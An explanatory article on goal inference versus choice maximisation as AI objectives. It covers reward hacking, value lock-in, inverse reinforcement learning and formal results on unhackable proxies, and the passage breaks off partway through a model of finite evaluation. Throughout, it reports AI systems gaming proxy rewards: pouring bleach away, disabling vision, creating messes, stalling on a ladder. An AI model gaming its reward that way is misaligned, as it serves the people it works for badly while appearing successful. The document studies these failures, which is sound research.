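# Goal inference and choice maximisation in AI objectives: reward hacking, value lock-in and attempts to avoid both

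## What are the two ways of giving an assistant its objective?

An AI assistant is a program or robot that acts on a person's behalf. Its designers have to give it an objective, which is a standard for ranking its possible actions. The natural standard is what the person wants, but the assistant usually can't observe that directly. People give incomplete instructions, change their minds, and often couldn't spell out what they want if asked.

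In goal inference, the assistant estimates the person's goal from their behaviour, choices or feedback, and pursues that estimate. In choice maximisation, the assistant doesn't estimate the goal, but acts to increase the range of outcomes the person can bring about, whatever they turn out to want. Both methods can fail. An assistant with a mistaken estimate can score very well by its own measure while serving the person badly. An assistant can also hold people to values they have given up if nobody can revise its objective.

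### Two storerooms

Suppose a person walks down a corridor towards two storerooms, A and B, to fetch something. A heavy crate blocks each door. The person can't move the crates, but a robot in the corridor can. The robot has no information about which storeroom the person wants.

A goal-inferring robot starts with a goal set, the list of candidate goals that it considers possible, which here are A and B. The person drifts to the left, which is more typical of someone going to A, so the robot raises its probability for A and soon moves that crate. If the estimate is right, the help is nearly ideal, because the robot spends no effort on the other door. But if the person was only stepping around a puddle, the robot has opened a room that nobody needs. It also has to put the crate somewhere, and if the nearest free floor is in front of B, the person is now worse off than before.

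Something very close to this happened in a simulation in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020). A simulated person headed for a goal square on a grid, and an assistant could shift blocks that were too heavy for the person. When the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal, it sometimes moved a block onto the goal square. The person then stood on a neighbouring square and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence about the goal, so the two stayed stuck.

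The goal set can also be wrong from the start. The person in the corridor may have come for the fuse box on the wall between the two doors. A robot whose list contains only A and B will divide its probability between them whatever the person does, so it may well block the fuse box with a crate.

A choice-maximising robot has no such list. It compares what the person could do after each of its own possible moves. The person can reach neither room with both crates in place, one room with one crate gone, and either room with both gone. So the robot clears both doors and leaves the crates where they block nothing. Because it doesn't guess which room the person wants, one of the crates it moves was never in their way, and they may have to wait while the robot moves it.

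Du and colleagues' paper on AvE, or "assistance via empowerment", measures a person's range of choices by their empowerment, which is roughly how much their actions can affect what happens. The paper gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a goal-inferring robot wrongly settles on B. A robot that uses empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person wouldn't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C. A door adds to the person's range of choices only if they can use it to get somewhere new, so counting open doors would be the wrong way to measure that range.

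A robot that has the right goal must still decide how much of the task to take over. Du and colleagues describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could move the objects aside or carry the person to the far end. Both get the person there, but being carried leaves the person passive. Choice maximisation tends to favour moving the objects. However, Du and colleagues found goal inference preferable when the goal set was small and contained the true goal.

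Later work on choice maximisation includes *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in which Heitzig and Potham (2025) explore requiring AI agents to empower humans explicitly and to manage the balance of power between humans and the agents. They treat power, meaning the ability to pursue diverse goals, as essential to wellbeing.

### The basic terms

Most of the work on both approaches uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. A state is everything relevant at one moment, which in the corridor means the positions of the person, the robot and the two crates. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as pushing the crate at A to the left. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, for example "if the person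 comes within two metres of A, move the crate at A". The person has a policy too, and the robot doesn't know it. In Du and colleagues' set-up, the person's policy may also be too poor to ever reach the goal without help.

A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and designers build the robot to maximise the total score over time, usually with later points counting for somewhat less. In the corridor, a good reward function would give a point when the person enters the storeroom they wanted, but only the person knows which one that is. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the human and the AI share one reward function and only the human knows what it is.

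Since the robot can't compute that score, its designers have to make it optimise a proxy objective, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The amount such a robot cleans might ordinarily be proportional to the bleach it uses, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

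That is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy objective while doing badly by the true one. Amodei and colleagues give other examples. A robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess can switch off its own vision, and one that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make new messes. In these cases the score is high, and it is correct under the rule as written. If the corridor robot clears the wrong door once, that looks more like an ordinary mistake, and it isn't obvious when a wrong estimate of someone's goal becomes reward hacking.

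Value lock-in occurs when one set of values stays in force and is very hard to change. If the company that owns the corridor builds in the rule "staff want storeroom A" and seals the software, the robot will still clear A every morning years later, when everything useful is in B. The people who coined and spread the term meant something much larger. The topic page *Value lock-in* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good, uses it only for the values that determine the long-term future of all life originating on Earth. In a passage that opens Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass. People can shape the glass while it is hot, but once it sets, changing it becomes much harder, whether the shape is beautiful or deformed.

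*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, describes lock-in as the point at which the values that control actions stop changing, and objects that MacAskill mixes up different things under the term. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the link to AI most clearly in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values. Institutions built on such AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about feasibility and doesn't establish how likely anyone is to do this.

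### Where the question comes from

In the essay *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, Sam Brown asks whether there is a way to balance goal inference and choice maximisation that is robust to both reward hacking and value lock-in. The *Value lock-in* page lists the essay under 16 November 2022 and links to it on Brown's website.

This is one of seven questions in the essay that Brown could not answer. The others range from whether all moral change is an accident of history to whether debate between language models could explore open-ended topics. Brown says these are personal questions and do not represent a wider research community. The essay reports no experiment, and the forum's listing shows no comments under it, so the essay alone is weak evidence that this is a recognised open problem. The idea of a hybrid did have a precedent. Two years earlier, Du and colleagues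 had suggested hybrid methods as future work to improve assistance, because goal inference was faster when it worked and empowerment worked more often when the goal set was large or wrong. Brown added the requirement that a hybrid withstand both dangers, and doubted the usual method of mixing the two objectives by a fixed weight.

Brown arrives at the question through paternalism, which is interference with a person against their will on the grounds that it is good for them. Some paternalism is plainly fine, such as pulling a child out of the path of a car without their consent. Cases involving adults are harder. In *Identity Threat*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi describes Tina, who is fond of her younger sister Ursula but doesn't trust her judgement. Ursula tends to pick the less demanding course of study, and Tina believes she should step in to get Ursula into the university that suits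 her best. Tina may be right about the universities, but Cholbi is concerned with the disrespect in what she does.

An assistant that infers goals can end up in Tina's position without anyone planning it. Brown draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI system might be aligned with: literal instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, the person's well-being, and what morality requires. The corridor example shows how much room for judgement these leave. If the person says "A", a robot that follows literal instructions clears A. If the person means the room with the printer paper, which someone moved to B last week, a robot that follows intentions clears B. The person would probably be grateful in either case. But if the person wants A because the biscuits are there, a robot that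 serves well-being leaves the crate where it is, because the biscuits are bad for them. It's hard to say exactly where in this sequence the robot stops interpreting the person's request and starts correcting it.

Brown responds by trying to "un-ask" the question of human values. An assistant would try to be useful without taking a position on what is good for the person, and choice maximisation is the main candidate method. The robot that clears both doors doesn't have to judge whether the biscuits are good for the person. Brown worries that an assistant's interpretation of what a person wants may contain a paternalistic judgement, which may then become a permanent part of the system. Brown grants that this can look like a secondary problem, since a future shaped by somebody's values might seem better than human extinction. Brown says he works on it anyway because few others do, and because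 he is personally concerned for people stuck in a value system they didn't choose.

Brown also sees that un-asking can't be complete, because anyone who sets out to protect meaningful choice has to make a value judgement about which choices are meaningful. The robot that treats the storerooms as options worth opening, and the colour of the crates as irrelevant, has made a small judgement of this kind. With two people in the corridor it would have to make a larger one, because moving a crate out of one person's path may put it in the other's. Brown compares this to the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that wants to stay tolerant has to be intolerant of intolerance.

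### Does each danger belong to one approach?

Goal inference and fixed proxies each carry more than one danger, so a designer can't assume that mixing them will let each make up for the weakness of the other. Goal inference can lead to reward hacking, because the assistant optimises an estimate that may be wrong. A fixed proxy, such as a measure of choice that the designers write down once, can lead to value lock-in, because nothing the person does afterwards can alter it.

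The first half of this pairing has some support. Amodei and colleagues point out that a learned reward function may be open to hacking if it gives absurdly high values in even one direction that the designers failed to check. But an inferred goal can also become locked in. Among possible defences against reward hacking, they list training a reward function ahead of time, for instance from recordings of behaviour, and then fixing it so that the system can't influence its own score. They note that the system then can't learn anything more about the reward. In the corridor example, the robot would watch the staff for a month, conclude that they want A, and never update again. Brown's own argument doesn't fit the pairing either, since the judgements that Brown fears will become permanent are ones an assistant makes while interpreting what people want.

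The second half looks no safer. A measure of choice is itself a proxy for people's freedom to live as they like, and an assistant can score well on it without serving them. A corridor robot with a crude measure, one point for every door the person can open, could partition storeroom A into six cupboards. More careful measures have gaps too. Amodei and colleagues considered keeping a machine's own empowerment low to limit its impact. They found that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, but not how large the effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives its owner one yes-or-no choice, so it adds no more empowerment than the switch on a desk lamp. When Du and colleagues replaced exact empowerment with an approximation that needed less computation, their assistant occasionally blocked the person's goal, which their method was meant to prevent.

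Better definitions might close these gaps, but there are reasons to doubt it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces empowerment and related concepts to everyday intuitions about free will, which are an unreliable basis for an exact formula. The essay is part of a search for versions of related concepts, such as manipulation and respect for preferences, that would still hold when a system optimises against them.

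It seems more promising to consider two properties of an objective separately: how closely it matches what people want when an assistant optimises it hard, and whether anyone can still change it. Reward hacking depends on the first, and the risk of lock-in depends on the second. An estimated goal or a measure of choice can do badly on both. For example, the sealed robot that clears A every morning would be no easier to correct if its makers had sealed in a rule about counting doors instead.

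## How does an assistant infer a goal, and how does it get it wrong?

The standard tool for inferring a goal is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. For each goal on its list, the assistant calculates how likely someone with that goal would be to act as this person just did. It then raises the probability of the goals that best fit the behaviour.

### Three steps towards storeroom A

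The corridor robot starts with a goal set of two storerooms, A and B. It also needs a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each goal before the person moves. Since it has no information about the person, it assigns each room a probability of 0.5.

Next, the assistant needs a rule for how likely a person with a given goal is to take a given step. The usual rule is the Boltzmann-rational model, which describes someone who picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the most popular model of this kind. The model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value, meaning the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come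 closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose a step towards the room the person wants is worth 1, and a step towards the other room is worth 0. With β = 1, someone who wants A steps towards A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Someone who wants B takes the same step with probability 0.27. Each step towards A therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^β, or about 2.7. After three such steps the odds are e^(3β) to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the robot gives A a probability of 0.95.

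The robot still has to act without being certain, so it can compare its actions by expected cost, which is the cost under each goal weighted by the probability of that goal. Suppose that dropping A's crate in front of B, instead of carrying it clear, saves the person five seconds if they want A and delays them by a minute if they want B. If the probability that they want A is 0.95, the expected saving is 4.75 seconds and the expected loss is 3 seconds, so the robot drops the crate.

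*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that works this way. It starts by giving each possible goal equal probability, assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It also treats spoken requests as evidence, using a language model to estimate how likely a person with a given plan would be to make them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against letting an assistant count its own behaviour as evidence, because a robot that has stood still might conclude that the person has a goal that needs no help. CLIPS avoids this by drawing conclusions only from what the person does and says.

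### From a list of goals to a reward function

A person may care about speed, noise and safety all at once, so the assistant often can't pick their goal from a short list of destinations. It has to work out how much each concern matters. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a whole reward function from behaviour. It follows the same pattern as the corridor example, with reward functions as the candidates. Some methods keep a probability for every candidate, but many popular ones keep only the candidate that makes the observed behaviour most likely. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) explains that they do this because it copes better with large problems.

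Learning from human preferences uses people's answers to questions instead of their observed behaviour. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a common version in which a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. In the model, the difference between the total rewards of the two stretches determines how likely the person is to pick the first. The formula is the same as in the corridor example, so a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Training then adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Van Roy notes that choices of this kind have played an important role in guiding modern AI products, so the corridor robot's mistakes matter for those products too.

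### When the robot misjudges the person

Suppose the person in the corridor is distracted, and their real β is 0.2. They step towards the room they want only 55% of the time, so three steps towards A are weak evidence. The odds in favour of A are e^0.6, about 1.8 to 1, so the right probability for A is 0.65. The robot, which assumes β = 1, still assigns A a probability of 0.95.

Room A is more likely in both cases, so the robot should clear A first. But when the probability of A is 0.65, dropping the crate in front of B loses 21 seconds and saves about three, in expectation. The wrong β doesn't change the order of the goals, but it makes the robot take a risk it should avoid.

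In inverse reinforcement learning, a wrong β can do even less harm. β appears in the formula only multiplied by the value of an action, so a method that can fit any reward function makes up for a wrong β by scaling all the rewards up or down, which doesn't change its ranking of policies.

Other mistakes do change the ranking. If a person wants B but wrongly thinks its door is locked, they may settle for A. A robot that knows the door is unlocked, and assumes the person knows it too, will conclude that they prefer A. Similarly, an impatient person may choose a small reward nearby over a larger one further off, and a robot that assumes they are patient will conclude that they prefer the smaller reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, or to a wrong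 account of how actions change the world. The Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many other errors, but a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none.

Chan and colleagues tested how much such errors matter in simulations. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the robot's estimate. Some were short-sighted, for instance, and others overestimated their control over chance events. When the robot treated a person with a systematic bias as merely noisy, its estimate could end up worse than the one it had before watching them.

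However, a robot with the right model of a person's bias learned more from some biased people than from perfectly rational ones. In one driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their behaviour reveals the preference. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a robot that models the right type of bias, but not its exact strength, does better than one that uses the noisy model.

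No model of people will be perfect, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Hong and colleagues prove this for settings with continuous actions. For any model and any recorded behaviour, they can construct a hypothetical person who is very close to the model but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot recorded.

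They then prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition, which is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person turn away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward function is at most a constant times the average difference between the model and the real person, so a slightly wrong discount rate would distort the estimate only slightly.

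Hong and colleagues tested this on people by having ten participants play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The robot had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. As the researchers made the robot's model more like the real players, its estimate of the position improved, and they saw no sign of small modelling errors causing huge mistakes. This is encouraging, but their proofs assume that the behaviour identifies a single reward function, and they found a simple navigation problem that violates the extra condition.

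### When the true goal is not on the list

Now suppose the person has come for the fuse box, which hangs a little nearer to A than to B. Their first three steps towards it are also steps towards A. The robot does the same calculation and gives A a probability of 0.95.

More evidence can't correct this, because the fuse box isn't on the list. Its probability is zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. The calculation only compares A with B, and A explains the steps better than B. If the designers had listed the fuse box and given each of the three goals a prior of one third, the same steps would have left A and the fuse box at 0.49 each, and the robot would have had good reason to wait.

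*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes the same failure in a robot arm. A person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay further from her. The robot doesn't track distance from people, but it does track distance from the table, which the push happens to change. So it learns to move closer to the table.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot considers which of its candidate goals is right, but not whether any of them is. The paper proposes that the robot estimate β along with the goal. If the person's behaviour seems almost random under every candidate goal, something is probably missing from the list.

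In the corridor example, this warning works for some paths but not others. Suppose the robot starts out thinking β = 1 and β = 0.2 are equally likely. If the person takes three steps towards A and then three back towards B, the path fits neither room well and is twice as likely under β = 0.2 as under β = 1. The robot lowers its estimate of β and can stop and ask. But if the person walks three steps straight towards the fuse box, the path is 1.6 times as likely under β = 1, so the robot becomes more confident in its model even though the model is leading it to the wrong conclusion.

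Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may want something the robot can't represent, even when the robot can still explain the person's actions so far. They expect this to happen more often as the robot's set of possible objectives becomes richer, because a rich set can explain almost any single action. The robot would then need a lot of varied input before it could rule out every candidate. Adding objectives therefore makes the true goal less likely to be missing, but also makes its absence harder to notice.

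### When behaviour fits opposite preferences

Even if the assistant considers every possible goal, a person's behaviour may not show which one is right. Someone who goes to A every morning may want the printer paper or the biscuits. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat this ambiguity as a basic feature of inferring goals from behaviour, since people can do the same thing for different reasons. In this case, moving the biscuits to B and seeing where the person goes would help.

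Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no such experiment can remove. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour with all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Someone who walks to A could want A and be competent at getting it, or could want B and always do the opposite of what would get them there.

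Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The same person could have no preferences and follow a fixed routine, want each thing they do for its own sake, or always choose what they hate most. More observation can't help, because the result holds even if the robot can predict the person perfectly.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the robot rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the odd explanations are among the simplest, because they contain little more than the behaviour itself. A realistic account takes more information, because it has to specify each of a person's biases and how strong it is. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the claim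 that someone wants the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the claim that they want it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, and they give arguments for this but no proof. The result about reversed preferences doesn't need that conjecture, although it does assume a reasonable programming language. In practice nobody builds a robot that models people as perfectly perverse. Designers who use a Boltzmann-rational model with a positive β rule out that possibility before the robot sees any data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such choices normative assumptions. They think people use similar assumptions to judge one another's motives, which would explain why those judgements often agree.

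This matters for Brown's worry about paternalism. When the person takes a biscuit, the robot can record a preference for biscuits or a lapse by someone who wants to eat well. It can't tell which is right from the person's behaviour without an assumption about when people act against their own interests. If the designers treat every choice as a preference, the robot will help people make mistakes, but if they allow for mistakes, they have to decide which choices count as mistakes.

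### Mistaking means for ends

A choice may also reflect what a person expects to happen later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026; first posted 2025) shows how badly this can mislead an assistant. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case her assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. In the second case, vegetables are an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and health is her terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake.

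In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its value also counts what is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a learned reward function mixes some value in with the reward. Their example is a world with three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, which leads to the goal, which has a large reward. From the goal, the assistant returns to the ordinary state. In every state the assistant can choose to move or stay. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay in the intermediate state forever, earning −1 per step.

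A small error in the learned reward function can keep the assistant from reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average to leave. A full circuit lasts about 102 steps and earns 999, or nearly 10 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 50 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the assistant get that far. By this measure, a circuit earns 1,050, or a little over 10 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step. The assistant therefore stays there and never reaches the goal. Any value above about 10, or 1% of what the goal is worth, would have the same effect.

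Marklund and colleagues prove this in general for their three-state world. If value makes up at least some fixed share of the learned reward function, however small, the assistant will choose the worst possible policy when the goal is rewarding enough and the ordinary state takes long enough to leave.

The usual way of learning from preferences produces this mixture. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. The standard model adds up only the reward within each stretch of behaviour, so it predicts that people will be indifferent between two stretches that both miss the treasure. People are likely to prefer the one that gets closer, and the model can fit that choice only by assigning reward to getting closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps, and their choices reflect the value of where each step leads, then with unlimited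 data the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant.

Something similar happened to a system that learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward function gave points for being high on the ladder, and the system climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The theorem applies only to the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the goal is hard to reach repeatedly and an unrewarding step on the way is easy to repeat. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success and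 nothing more once the patient is cured, it may keep asking for short successes.

This also makes Hong and colleagues' result less reassuring. They bound the error in the reward function, but say they can't bound the harm it does without knowing where the assistant will act, because some environments magnify small errors. Marklund's three-state example is such an environment. Van Roy describes a possible fix, in which the model of how people choose includes the value of the final state, and reward and value are learned separately. But Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two perfectly, and in their example a small error in separating them is enough to cause the failure.

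### Where inference works

Goal inference can still work well when designers know what people might want, as Du and colleagues' grid simulation showed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wanted one of four gems and the assistant could fetch keys or open doors. Given the person's movements and one spoken request, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human participants. Some puzzles were deliberately ambiguous, so a perfect score was impossible.

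The spoken request made a large difference. The same method gave the true goal a probability of only 0.31 when it used movements alone, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess among four gems. This suggests that designers can gain a lot by letting people say something about what they want, even vaguely.

CLIPS could also help sensibly when it was still unsure of the person's goal. In one puzzle, the person asked for a red door and there were two. One led to both the blue and the green gem, so CLIPS opened it.

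In all these puzzles, the list of possible goals was short and included the true one. CLIPS checks every combination of goal and plan, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say becomes unworkable when there are too many. They suggest focusing computation on the most likely candidates. That would let the assistant handle a longer list, but it still couldn't infer that the person had come for the fuse box if the fuse box wasn't on the list.

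## When does a wrong goal estimate turn into reward hacking?

A wrong estimate of someone's goal turns into reward hacking when the assistant finds behaviour that scores better by the estimate but worse by the real goal. The errors in the estimate determine whether such behaviour exists. If it does, whether the assistant finds it depends on how hard the assistant optimises and how much it can do.

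Suppose the corridor robot overestimates how much the staff dislike noise. The mistake hardly matters if the robot only chooses which door to clear first, but if it plans the whole day's work, it may choose to move nothing because that is the quietest plan.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish errors in an objective from a system's failure to achieve it. A trained system usually falls short of the objective its developers gave it, because the model can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, the training data are limited, and training stops before it reaches the best solution. A robot that tries to clear A and drives into the wall has failed in this way. In reward hacking, the system does well on its objective, but the objective is flawed. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance how far a flawed objective can be optimised before results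 get worse, so they call for a limit on optimisation.

### Unhackable estimates

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return (the total reward a policy earns on average) can never lower the expected true return. An unhackable proxy can give two policies the same score when one is really better, but it can never rank the worse one higher.

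In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. A reward function that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because no choice of rooms scores higher than another under it but lower by the owner's values. A function that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

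That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. An unhackable proxy is much harder to find if the robot can follow a stochastic policy, which chooses between actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose that each morning the corridor robot either clears A, clears B or stays idle. Access to either room is worth one point to the staff, but the robot's estimate is 1 for A and 0.9 for B.

If the robot has to do the same thing every morning, this estimate is unhackable. It puts A slightly above B when they are really equal, but it correctly puts both above staying idle.

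The estimate becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. Over 100 mornings, clearing B every time earns 100 real points and 90 estimated points. Clearing A with a probability of 95% each morning, and otherwise staying idle, earns 95 points on average by either measure. Switching from the first routine to the second therefore raises the robot's average estimated score by 5 and lowers its average real score by 5.

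A graph shows why this is so hard to avoid. The horizontal axis is the expected number of mornings spent on A, and the vertical axis is the expected number spent on B. Every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are always A, always B and always idle. A policy's total reward is the mornings spent on A times the points for A, plus the mornings spent on B times the points for B. Policies with the same total therefore lie on a straight line, and all the lines for one reward function are parallel.

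The lines for the real reward slope down at 45 degrees, and the lines for the estimate are slightly steeper. One line of each kind passes through every point inside the triangle. Between the two lines is a thin wedge of policies that score higher than the policy at that point by the estimate, but lower in reality. Unless the lines coincide, the wedge is never empty, however small the angle, because the robot can adjust its probabilities by any small amount in any direction.

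In larger environments the graph has more dimensions, but the argument is similar. Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by its visit counts, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits usually counting for less. The expected return is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s and F(s, a) is the visit count. The return is linear in the visit counts, so policies with the same return still lie on a flat surface, and the surfaces for different returns are parallel.

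Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and the set of all stochastic policies that depend only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either at least one is trivial, meaning every policy earns the same return, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. Doubling every reward, for example, gives an equivalent function. The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward.

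The result also holds when the robot can choose only from policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small, or only from nearly deterministic policies, because these sets still leave room to vary a policy slightly in every direction.

A finite set of policies, such as the robot's three fixed routines, is different. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every true reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. But they prove only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward function may have no way to recognise it.

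Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, and a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. If the corridor robot optimised its estimate perfectly, it would clear A every morning, and the staff would get their full 100 points. A proxy for dishwashing also counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a robot that solves climate change instead of washing up, although a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that.

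The theorem applies equally to a reward function that an assistant inferred from behaviour and to one that an engineer wrote by hand, because it does not depend on how the designers arrived at the proxy.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Optimising a flawed proxy often helps at first. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Each further unit of either uses twice as many resources as the one before.

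Suppose an optimiser that measures only happiness starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty. It could raise happiness to 4 while leaving beauty alone, which would increase the true value from 4 to 6. That uses up the spare resources, so it can then get more happiness only by giving up beauty. It trades away all the beauty for another quarter of a unit of happiness, and the true value drops to 4.25.

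That is still slightly better than the start. If the same optimiser started with 3 units of each, it would reduce the true value from 6 to 4.25. Neth argues that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if some unmeasured feature matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for driving it to its minimum. In the model Neth studies, maximising the proxy drives every unmeasured feature to its minimum because all the features compete for the same resources.

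Experiments have produced the same rise and fall. Skalse and colleagues describe results by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the proxy score and the true score rose together until the true score suddenly collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. This happened both with rewards learned from people and with rewards written by hand. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the effect of increasing optimisation against a learned reward model, and Neth describes their curves as similar to the one in the example.

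These curves suggest stopping early. Neth considers optimising until things start to get worse, then stopping to build a better proxy. This works only if someone notices the decline and the AI system lets people switch it off.

Designers could instead try to specify a reward function that stays safe however hard an AI optimises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the minimum information this would take for rewards that depend only on outcomes and that designers fix in advance. In the paper's simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others. The AI can bring about only some of the outcomes, and the designers don't know which, so they have to identify many safe ones.

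Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the AI can attain one outcome in a million, and the designers want a safe result at least half the time. The formula then gives a minimum of about 4 million bits. Each answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so the designers would have to answer at least that many questions. Safe outcomes might be far rarer in realistic settings, which would make the minimum higher.

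The weak point of this result is its assumption that outcomes are unrelated. Someone who objects to a crate in front of B will probably object to a crate slightly to the left of it, so the AI should learn about many outcomes from each answer. Marklund and colleagues extend their result to groups of similar outcomes, but only for the extreme case in which one answer settles a whole group and gives no information about the others. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

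They also prove that a moderate amount of optimisation can be useful. An AI that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designers' wishes is safe but useless. An untrained robot that falls over and stays there is one example. Under a mild condition, some combination of reward function and optimisation pressure does better than such an AI, however little information the designers can supply. But the proof doesn't give the right level of pressure for any particular system, so it doesn't resolve Maier and colleagues' concern.

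### Does hacking follow from finite evaluation?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that any AI agent that optimises against a limited evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

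In Wang and Huang's model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort between several qualities of its work. Effort improves each quality with diminishing returns. Each quality has a true weight w, which is how much the person values it. The evaluation covers only some of the qualities and gives each of these a reward weight r. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the person's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent gives a covered quality the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an uncovered one the weight (1 − λ)w.

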